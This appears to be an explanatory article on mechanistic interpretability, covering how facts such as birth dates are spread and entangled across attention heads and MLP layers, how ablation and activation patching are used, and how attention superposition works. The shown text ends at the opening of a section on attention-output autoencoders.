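# Entangled and disentangled knowledge in the heads and layers of language models

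## What does it mean for knowledge to be entangled across heads and layers?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns facts and skills through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good. Ordinary training does not reserve a place in the network for any one fact. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained models, usually find that a piece of knowledge depends on several parts of the network and that those parts have other functions too. Two pieces of knowledge are entangled when they share parts of the network in such a way that changing one disturbs the other.

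Knowledge is hard to observe directly, so experiments study behaviours. A behaviour is something a model does that researchers can test on a set of prompts, such as giving people's dates of birth. A part is any piece of the network that researchers can switch off or change, from a single neuron to a whole layer.

### The transformer and its shared stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At each token position, this vector is the starting value of a running total called the residual stream. The stream passes through the layers in order. Each layer has attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block called the MLP. Every head and every MLP reads the stream and adds its result back in.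 After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's most likely next token.

This additive picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still builds on it. For a model with L layers it comes to one line:

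final stream = token embedding + (heads + MLP of layer 1) + … + (heads + MLP of layer L)

An attention head moves information between token positions. Given the prompt "Ada Lovelace was born on", a head at work on the last token can look back at the name and copy across something that earlier layers wrote there. Where the head looks and what it copies are separate computations. Its QK circuit multiplies the stream at the current position by a query matrix and the stream at each available position by a key matrix, compares the results, and converts the comparisons into attention weights that add up to one. Its OV circuit multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a value matrix V and an output matrix O. With Aᵢⱼ for the weight that position i gives to position j, and xⱼ for the stream at j, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

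Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues point out that a layer's combined attention output equals the sum of the outputs from running each head alone. Textbooks often describe the heads as one unit because the software stacks their results and multiplies the stack by a single large matrix, but the two calculations are equivalent. Because each head's output is a separate term in the sum, a head can be removed cleanly.

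The MLP works on one token position at a time. It maps the stream onto a larger set of neurons, often four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and maps the result back. Roughly, heads move information between positions, while MLPs transform it and look up facts.

Each part of the model adds its output to the same sum, so the logits can be split into one contribution per part if layer normalisation (a rescaling step) is treated as fixed for the given input. Behaviours do not split in the same way, because each later part takes the sum of all earlier outputs as its input and responds nonlinearly. Removing an early head therefore also changes the outputs of later heads and MLPs, so the effects of removing several parts need not add up.

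Two behaviours can share the residual stream without being entangled. The stream has many dimensions, and each head typically works in only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without interacting. But space in the stream is limited. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

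### Distributed, polysemantic, entangled

A behaviour is distributed when it depends on several parts. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured this in models that take both pictures and text, on questions where the picture conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads push towards the answer from learned knowledge. Switching off all 21 flips the model's answer on some questions, and on 85.5% of those questions, switching off any one head does not. Removing a single head still cuts the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. In a smaller model, PaliGemma 3B, the share of such questions that no single head can flip is only 35.3%, and one head accounts for 60.3% of the group's effect. The degree of distribution therefore differs between models. Distribution may be common within a single attention layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention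 with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that about 25% of the attention units it recovered are spread across several heads. It attributes this to attention superposition, in which a layer contains more attention behaviours than heads.

A part of a model is polysemantic when it serves several unrelated behaviours. One clear example is the head L12H0 in *Successor Heads* (2023). On some texts it promotes the next item in a sequence ("second" after "first"), on others it promotes an acronym of words seen earlier, and on others it copies a previous token. Most heads seem to be polysemantic. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected by hand the ten features, or recurring patterns of activity, most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. From this inspection,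 they estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The definition that Barez and colleagues give for neurons is stricter, because it requires that intervening on the neuron shift the behaviour tied to each concept.

Entanglement is a relation between two behaviours. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for it in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They defined each task's circuit as the attention heads and MLP blocks that scored as important on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on fresh examples. If each task relied on its own parts of the model, its accuracy should fall most when its own circuit is removed. With one method of scoring importance, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points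 more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The differences were small because the circuits overlapped. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

The same experiments also show that behaviours can be distributed without being badly entangled. When Li and Subramani built the circuits from single MLP neurons, the two gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. Each task still relied on many neurons, but mostly not the ones the other tasks used. One task did not show this, because removing its neuron circuit left its accuracy unchanged. The neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of those important for any one example, so this separable core is far from everything the behaviour relies on. Addition was partly separable even at the coarser level of heads and blocks. Removing the parts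 found in its circuit but not in another task's reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

So entanglement always depends on the kind of change one makes. The same behaviours in the same model can be inseparable when one removes whole heads and MLP blocks but fairly separable when one removes neurons. Pieces finer than neurons may separate behaviours better still. *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes splitting the weight matrices of a small language model, with 67 million parameters, into about 10,000 simple components. One component recognised the eyes of emoticons, and rewriting it made the model complete every emoticon as a shocked face, with side effects about as low as those of ordinary retraining. This was only one edit to one narrow behaviour in a small model, and retraining still performed better.

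### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching off part of a model to see what changes. The experimenter first runs the model on prompts for some behaviour and records its accuracy, or how far the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's. The experimenter then reruns the same prompts but replaces the chosen part's output with a neutral value, so that later parts work on the altered stream. The drop is the loss of accuracy between the two runs.

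The neutral value can be zero or the part's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind any such experiment, including which token positions are affected and whether the suspected parts are removed or everything except them. Drops from two papers are comparable only if their experiments used the same choices.

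A drop in performance shows that the model relied on the ablated part for those prompts, but not what it used the part for. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the residual stream carries the information that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence concerns a location. An ablation that damages any of this information will hurt the answer. Removing a large enough set of parts hurts almost any behaviour, so Li and Subramani also removed random sets of the same size and composition for comparison.

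Activation patching is a narrower test because it takes the replacement value from another prompt. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one part, such as an MLP. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that MLP's output with the saved one. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", the MLP carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching finds only parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. This excludes parts that handle only English or the request for a location, but it also means the method can't detect how the model handles anything else the prompts have in common.

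Pasting from a corrupted prompt into a clean one (noising) tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, while pasting from the clean prompt into a corrupted one (denoising) tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can disagree. Suppose a third part produces the right answer if either A or B supplies the right input. Noising only A or only B does nothing, because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the third part needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute the gaps in published circuits mostly to the either-or arrangement, because most search methods rely on noising.

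Successful denoising does not show that the patched part worked out the answer. A part late in the network receives the work of all the parts before it, so patching in its clean output can restore an answer that was computed earlier. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore treats a patching result as evidence that intervening on the patched parts is sufficient to change the behaviour. Calling those parts *the* mechanism would require showing that they are necessary and that no other route exists. In an idealised model, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that parts can be sufficient without being necessary: patching any one of several parts flips a decision, but ablating any one of them does not.

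### An invented example

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about dates of birth and 90% of questions about capital cities. An experimenter ablates three of its heads, alone and in pairs. The figures below are invented.

| Heads ablated | Drop on dates of birth (points) | Drop on capital cities (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 34 |
| A and B | 70 | 2 |
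| A and C | 35 | 35 |
| B and C | 36 | 34 |

Someone who tested only one head at a time would put dates of birth in head C and ignore A and B. The fourth row overturns that reading. Without A and B the model has nearly lost dates of birth, although it barely missed either head alone. A simple quantity, the interaction term, picks this out:

interaction(A, B) = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B) = 70 − 5 − 6 = 59

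A large positive value indicates that the parts back each other up. For heads A and C, the term is 35 − 5 − 30 = 0, so they contribute independently.

Dates of birth are distributed over all three heads. Head C contributes to both dates and capitals. Whether that makes it polysemantic depends on whether the two behaviours count as unrelated, since C might do one job that both need, such as finding the name in the question. The entanglement is asymmetric. An engineer can remove most of the dates by ablating A and B, which lowers the score on capitals by 2 points. Removing capitals with these heads requires ablating C, which lowers the score on dates by 30 points.

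*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term and reports a real case in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads are mainly responsible for supplying "Mary". Ablating all three lowers the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate, which is called self-repair. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from ablating each one alone.

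A negative term is harder to interpret, partly because "redundancy" is used for both positive and negative terms. If A passes its result to B and B is useless without it, removing either one might lower the score by 70 points and removing both might still lower it by only 70, which gives 70 − 70 − 70 = −70. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a model that classifies particle jets, calls negative values redundancy. In its most extreme pair of heads, the single drops sum to 2.244 and the joint drop is 0.732, so removing at least one of the heads alone did more harm than removing both, which would not happen if the heads were spare copies of each other. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) also interprets a negative term in a medical language model as redundancy, based on a single unreplicated measurement. The term can also be negative because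 accuracy cannot fall below zero. If a model starts at 90% and removing either part lowers accuracy by 60 points, removing both cannot lower it by 120.

Measuring accuracy can also inflate the term. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and two heads each contribute 2 of them. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but removing both changes the lead to −1 and the answer becomes wrong. The heads look like strong backups for each other when measured by accuracy, even though their logit contributions just add and neither head changes its output when the other is removed. A positive term in accuracy therefore shows that the behaviour can survive some loss. Testing whether one part compensates for another requires measuring logits, as Gong and colleagues did.

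The term takes little compute to measure for one pair of heads, but far more for a whole model. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and almost half a million triples, and testing pairs alone can miss a behaviour with three interchangeable heads, since it can survive the loss of any two. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part by any score that examines each part separately in the intact model, so experimenters can't rely on such scores to choose which combinations to test.

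### What depends on the distinctions

Someone interpreting a model may list only some of the parts behind a distributed behaviour, and may give a polysemantic part a label that is wrong in other contexts. For example, "the date-of-birth head" would be a poor name for C, and the search that led to that name would have missed A and B.

Li and Subramani warn that correcting one fact, such as a date, by rewriting particular weight matrices may alter other behaviours that depend on those matrices. Their results apply less to methods that adjust a single direction in the residual stream, because those methods leave the rest of what a component does unchanged. Barez and colleagues add that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour.

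Erasure is the most demanding of the three because it must remove the behaviour without affecting anything else. In the invented table, removing heads A and B together lowers accuracy on dates of birth to 20% and leaves capitals at 88%, although both heads looked negligible when tested individually. Head C looked like the obvious target in those single-head tests, but removing it leaves accuracy on dates at 60% and lowers accuracy on capitals by 34 points.

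## Which parts of a model take part in recalling a date of birth?

A good model completes the prompt "Albert Einstein was born in the year" with 1879. It has to predict this answer at the last token, "year", which does not itself identify Einstein. Studies of factual recall suggest roughly the following process. Attention heads in the first layers combine "Albert" and "Einstein" at the last token of the name. MLPs in the early and middle layers then add facts about Einstein to the residual stream at that position, including many that are irrelevant to the prompt. Meanwhile, information about the relation, or the kind of fact requested, reaches the last position. Heads in the upper layers then attend to the name and copy the year to the last position, while other heads and MLPs raise the scores of years in general.

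The experiments behind this account mostly used other kinds of fact, such as the city of a landmark or the sport of an athlete. None of them traced a complete circuit for dates of birth, so the route described for Einstein is an inference. Two other lines of work studied birth dates directly. One trained small models on invented biographies, and the other found directions in the residual stream that shift the birth year a model gives.

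### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each prompt. In the clean run the model received a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". In the corrupted run they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually destroyed the answer. In the third run they kept the noise but restored the clean value of the stream at one token and one layer, then let the computation continue. Writing P for the probability of the right answer, they measured two quantities:

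total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one state restored) − P(corrupted)

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which was expected because the prediction is computed from them. The new finding was the early site, where MLPs had an indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

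To test how the early site works, Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state and repeated the restorations. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. The low layers had therefore been acting through the MLPs above them. Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP receives a representation of the subject and outputs remembered properties, that these outputs accumulate in the stream, and that attention in the upper layers copies the total to the prompt's last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

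Later work made the location somewhat less precise. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that causal tracing in practice restores several adjacent layers together, ten in one of its examples, so a peak at one layer describes a band of layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found much the same two sites in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, but also a strong effect of attention in the earliest layers at the subject's last token. It suggests that these attention heads recognise the name and join its tokens. Its follow-up test indicated that attention plays little part in retrieving facts about the subject.

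The early MLP site has also been found in other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, two of which generate text by filling in masked tokens and let each token attend to both earlier and later ones. In all four, the site was at the last subject token, and its effect came mainly from MLPs. Early attention also contributed, though less, in Qwen and in Dream, whose training started from Qwen's weights.

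### How the answer reaches the last token

Causal tracing shows where restoring information helps. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) instead blocks information to track how it moves. The method, attention knockout, sets the attention scores between two chosen positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer, which makes the attention weights zero. The researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject, or to the rest of the prompt, over nine layers at a time in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it normally completed correctly.

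Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. So the last position takes in the relation first and then the subject. This order was the same whichever came first in the sentence.

By the time attention at the last position reads from the subject's position, the residual stream there already contains much information related to the subject. Geva and colleagues used the model's final matrix to convert this stream into scores over the vocabulary, and took the top 50 tokens. In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of these tokens were words found in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 lowered the share of such words by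 about 88%, whereas switching off attention over ten layers lowered it by less than 30%. The conversion into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the gap between MLPs and attention is wide.

The model then has to select one of the subject's many attributes. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In the attention cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own stream, so the heads were doing more than passing on the top-ranked token.

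Geva and colleagues also examined the heads' weights. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the OV circuit of some head mapped a token of the subject directly to the answer. In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads, and the most frequently used heads each held hundreds. Heads therefore seem to store some associations themselves, which complicates the earlier picture in which MLPs store facts and attention copies them. Removing a head that holds hundreds of associations to erase one person's birth year would also affect the others.

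### Adding up the candidates

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, asked what each head contributes to the final logits. They split each head's effect on a candidate answer by the position it came from. With u for the candidate's vector in the final matrix, and layer normalisation held fixed, the part that comes from position j is:

Aᵢⱼ · (O V xⱼ) · u

Summing these terms separately over the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens gives each head a subject share and a relation share. Chughtai and colleagues called a head a subject head if its subject share was on average more than ten times its relation share, a relation head if the reverse held, and a mixed head otherwise. They worked mainly on Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

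Subject heads retrieve a particular category of fact about the subject, often whether or not it is relevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind without favouring the right one. For "England has the capital city of", the strongest relation head raises the score of London along with those of Paris, Delhi and Dublin. Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads depend on the subject by taking the outputs of the top five from a prompt about one athlete and substituting them into a prompt about another. On average, performance did not fall.

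Mixed heads draw on both the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", one mixed head adds 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's. The MLPs at the last position behave much like relation heads, but they raise the logits of a wider range of answers.

The right answer wins because it is the one candidate that fits both the subject and the relation. The figures below are invented to show the sum for Einstein. The year 1955 fits the subject, since he died in it, and 1900 fits the relation, since plenty of people in the training text were born then. (The example treats each year as a single token, though some models split years into two.)

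| Source of the contribution | 1879 | 1955 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Mixed heads | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| MLPs | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Total | 7.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Subject heads alone would produce 1955, and relation heads or MLPs alone would produce 1900. Together they put 1879 ahead by 2.2 logits, which gives it about 85% of the probability if these are the only three candidates.

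Removing either the subject heads' row or the mixed heads' row leaves 1879 ahead, but removing both puts 1900 ahead by 0.6. The contributions are simply added together, so this is another case where measuring only accuracy would make two groups of heads look like backups for each other.

Real outputs show traces of such sums. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top three tokens are France, Belgium and Paris. Belgium is a country, Paris is where the tower stands, and France is both.

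Chughtai and colleagues found that no single mechanism dominates. Excluding several parts that lower the right answer's logit, subject heads supplied 18% of that logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. The balance varies a good deal between relations. They tested this by removing only each group's direct contribution to the logits, so that self-repair wouldn't affect the measurement. For sports, removing the subject heads' contribution raised the model's loss by 17%, while removing the mixed heads' contribution raised it by 346%. For the main nutrient in a food, the increase was 190% for the subject heads and only 11% for the relation heads. These results don't establish which group would matter most for birth years.

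None of the 106 prompts, which cover ten relations, has a date as its answer. Chughtai and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand and mostly used clear-cut categories such as sports and countries. They also describe the boundaries between their types of head as somewhat arbitrary.

If the account extends to birth years, many of the parts involved would also be used in other behaviours. A relation head that promotes years for Einstein would promote them for everybody else. It might also take part in answering different kinds of questions, since one head in Pythia-2.8B, L13H31, is important for both sports and countries. The part of the sum specific to Einstein would come from his name, through the subject heads and mixed heads.

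That division is less clear in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favours basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it attends only to the relation's tokens. When they stopped those tokens from attending to the subject, the head favoured the same sports for every athlete. Earlier heads had evidently carried information about the athlete into the words "plays the sport of".

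The route also runs in only one direction, from the person to the fact. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this partly explains the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". On that view, training on a sentence about Einstein's birth strengthens the path from his name to the date but doesn't help the model answer who was born on 14 March 1879. They describe their evidence as indirect.

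### Looking inside the lookup

None of this explains how the MLPs turn a name into facts. A single name token is usually not enough to identify a person. A model has to associate Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball without doing the same for any Michael Duncan, so it needs something like a logical AND of the first name and surname. In the *Fact Finding* posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to fully explain how Pythia-2.8B does this in one narrow case, recalling the sports of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability.

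The researchers first removed everything the task did not need. Counting layers from zero, the heads in layers 0 and 1 combine the name's tokens, the MLPs from layer 2 onwards look up the athlete, and a few upper heads, especially L16H20, read out the sport. Replacing the whole readout with a linear classifier built from that head's weights lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. They then deleted all the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 on. Accuracy was still as high as 94% with enough MLP layers, and 85% when the lookup stopped at layer 6. So the model looks up the sport whenever the name appears, whatever question follows. For athletes with two-token names, this left five MLP layers that took the sum of two name vectors and gave the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set.

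Google DeepMind's team then "mostly failed", in its own words, to reverse-engineer those five layers. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons each recognise a full name and put out everything the model has learned about that person. It makes several predictions, and they turned out wrong. If neurons worked directly on the raw name, the MLPs would have no need of each other, but cutting the paths between them caused significant damage. The team also measured how far each neuron performs the AND itself, by comparing its activity across names:

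excess = f(Michael Jordan) − f(other first name, Jordan) − f(Michael, other surname) + f(neither)

The quantity is zero for a neuron that only adds up the two tokens. In neurons that feed the readout head, the neuron's own nonlinearity accounted for a median of only about 23% of the excess. Earlier MLPs had already done most of the combining.

A third test is more suggestive for dates. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could give, switched off each neuron in the five MLPs in turn, and recorded the effect on every fact. If neurons responded to Jordan as a whole, the same ones should have mattered for all nine facts. But the correlation between effects was very low for nearly every pair of facts. It was moderate for only one pair, the year of his NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics. The team suspected this was because both answers are years, but they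 hadn't predicted it and had no good explanation for it. One pair of facts about one person is at most a hint that facts about years share neurons.

A second hypothesis was that the early MLPs scramble each name into a nearly unique code and that later MLPs look the code up. The MLPs do scramble names. For a purely additive function, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, and most of the MLPs go 60 to 70% of the way towards completely breaking that equality. But the athlete's sport becomes readable gradually over the layers, with no clear boundary between scrambling and lookup. The team concluded that the strong version of the hypothesis is false and that a weaker version is very hard to test.

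At least one neuron had a recognisable role, responding more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia text, the same neuron also responded to "External" in the heading "External links", so it is probably polysemantic. It is therefore much easier to find which layers hold a fact than to work out how they hold it. Working out how layers hold birth dates would probably be harder than it was for sports, since the five layers had only three sports to tell apart.

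### Invented biographies

The studies above examined models that were already trained. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) controlled what the models read. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. They drew the birth dates at random from 67,200 possibilities (200 years, 12 months, 28 days), so a model could not guess them. They then trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

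When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models learned the text almost perfectly but answered questions about the held-out half with an average accuracy of only 9.7%. Larger models and longer training did not help. Accuracy was higher for birth dates, at 33%, which Allen-Zhu and Li attributed to the date always coming straight after the name. When they gave each person five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, average accuracy rose to 96.6%. With different wording but no shuffling, it was 41%.

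To find out why, they trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's last hidden layer at successive points in a biography. When the model had trained on a single biography of each person, the classifiers could rarely identify the employer until the word just before it, where they nearly always could. The model had tied the employer to the preceding details, such as the date of birth and university, so it couldn't recall the employer from the name alone. When the model had trained on five varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

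The same is true of the birth date when its position in the biography varies. When each person had a single biography with its sentences in random order, the classifier predicted the birth month correctly at the first of these points only 26.1% of the time, against 8.3% by chance, and in about a sixth of those biographies the date came next in the text. When each person had five biographies with the same sentences in different orders, the accuracy was 96.1%.

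The order of sentences can also link two facts. In one version of the data, the birth date always came before the birth city, though the wording and the order of other sentences varied. The classifier predicted the city much better at points after the date than before it. In effect, the model was using the date to help recall the city, so a model that lost the date might well lose some of its knowledge of the city too.

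These results show at which token a fact becomes available. Unlike the tracing experiments, they don't show which heads or MLPs supply it, because the classifiers read only the last layer. They do suggest that the route described at the start of this section, in which heads fetch a birth year from the name, works only if training has attached the year to the name, which varied text makes much more likely. Someone as famous as Einstein easily meets this condition. Varied text about famous people may also help the model recall facts about obscure ones, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that varying some people's biographies improved answers about others.

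A model that can recall a full date of birth may not be able to recall the day, month or year separately. A companion paper on manipulating knowledge, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports models that correctly gave an invented person's full date of birth, "June 27th, 1997", but struggled to give the year without first stating the month and day. Similarly, they could not tell whether someone was born in an even month without first naming the month. So "was born on" and "was born in the year" may require partly different behaviours, at least in models trained mostly on full dates. An experimenter who locates one of these behaviours in a model should test the other separately.

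### Birth year as a direction

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B, an ordinary pretrained model, for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way up the layers. They then used partial least squares regression, which searches for the few directions in a set of vectors that vary most closely with a target number. The target was the year the model gave, right or wrong. Seven directions, in a stream of 5,120 dimensions, accounted for 91% of the variation in those years. The same procedure with shuffled years found nothing useful.

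A direction can correlate with birth years without influencing the answer. Heinzerling and Inui therefore changed the stream along one direction u at a time, replacing x with x + αu in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. For Karl Popper, born in 1902, increasing α along one direction changed the model's answer to 1929, then 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Negative values gave 1882 and 1880. The answers changed in jumps, and not every direction gave such an orderly sequence. The direction that best matched the data produced 1619 for some negative values and 1888 for a larger one. Across 100 people not used in the fitting, the rank correlation between α and the year given was 0.84.

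Edits that changed the birth year the model gave also shifted the year of death it gave, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this shift may be appropriate, since a person born 50 years later would normally die later too. But side effects also appeared across the other numeric properties tested, such as population and elevation. In Llama 2 13B, edits had an average correlation of 0.85 with the property they targeted and 0.58 with the others. In the 7B model, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53, so the edits there were hardly specific.

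Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model uses one shared set of directions for numbers in general, or for small against large, and turns them into years or heights depending on context. The larger model may have more directions reserved for particular properties. They say this still needs to be checked. If they are right about the smaller model, the birth year is already entangled with other numbers in the stream before the upper heads read it, so selecting heads carefully would not be enough to separate them. The experiments don't show which MLPs write the birth year along these directions, or which heads read it.

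## Is one behaviour spread over several attention heads?

The studies of recall described so far treated each attention head as a unit with a role, such as fetching facts about a subject. Studies that break attention layers into smaller pieces suggest that a head is often the wrong unit. Many attention behaviours use several heads in the same layer, and some heads serve unrelated behaviours. Other behaviours depend mostly on one head, and removing only five heads can lower a model's score on maths problems by 60 points. These findings are compatible because a behaviour can depend heavily on a few heads that also do other work.

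### Five behaviours in two heads

GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, and a language model probably has to move far more than 12 kinds of information between tokens. Under attention superposition, a layer does this by spreading each behaviour over several heads, so that each head contributes to several behaviours.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model of attention behaviours spread over several heads. The researchers invented five behaviours, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. They applied all five to streams of random numbers to produce target outputs, then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce those outputs. The model received the five attention patterns and learned ten numbers. Each number set how much of one behaviour's attention pattern and OV circuit went into one head.

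Write m₁ₖ and m₂ₖ for the amounts of behaviour k in heads 1 and 2. Because each head blends patterns and OV circuits alike, it also moves one behaviour's content according to another's pattern. Over both heads, the strength with which k's pattern moves l's content is:

strength(k, l) = m₁ₖ · m₁ₗ + m₂ₖ · m₂ₗ

Ideally this would equal 1 when k and l are the same behaviour and 0 otherwise. Two heads can achieve that for at most two behaviours, because no more than two directions in a plane can all be perpendicular to each other. With five behaviours, some patterns must move some of the wrong content.

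Anthropic reported that the trained numbers formed a geometry much like that of an earlier toy model, in which a few dimensions hold many features. The table below gives an invented example, with the five behaviours spaced evenly around a circle. Each share is the square of the corresponding amount.

| Behaviour | Amount in head 1 | Amount in head 2 | Share from head 1 | Share from head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
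| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 10% | 90% |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | 65% | 35% |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | 65% | 35% |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 10% | 90% |

Only the sum of heads 1 and 2 looks like behaviour C. Whenever C's pattern is active, head 1 moves C's content and D's content equally, with a strength of 0.65 each, so someone who studied head 1 alone could not tell C from D. Head 2 adds 0.35 of C's content and subtracts 0.35 of D's, which brings the totals to 1.00 for C and 0.31 for D. Studying head 2 alone would be just as misleading, because it appears to remove D's content as strongly as it copies C's.

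The leftover 0.31 is interference. Anthropic found that packing appeared when the OV circuits were sparse, with most of their entries at zero, and tended not to appear when they were dense. This is probably because a sparse circuit writes to few dimensions, so the wrong content rarely reaches the dimensions another behaviour uses. The toy model is simpler than real attention because it receives the correct patterns ready-made, and its blended patterns can contain negative weights, which real attention weights never are. It shows that training can produce this kind of packing, but not that this happens in language models.

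A language model can also combine heads to do what one head can't. Suppose it has to produce 1879 after "Einstein … born" and 1955 after "Einstein … died". In both cases a head attends to "Einstein". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that the head's OV circuit receives only that source token, so "born" or "died" can change how strongly the head attends but not which year it copies. Several heads that attend with different strengths can together produce different years. *Gated Attention Blocks* reports that this sharing can be undone in toy models trained on such patterns. A modified attention block was trained to match the original one, with a penalty that favours sparse use of heads, and it assigned each shared pattern to a single head.

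### Forbidding features to use more than one head

Early evidence from real language models came from attention-output autoencoders. These small networks reconstruct a layer's attention output from a few active features, drawn from a list of thousands. Because the attention output is a sum over heads, researchers can also calculate how much each head contributed to a feature. Kissane and colleagues used these autoencoders to survey GPT-2 small and found features that several heads produce jointly.

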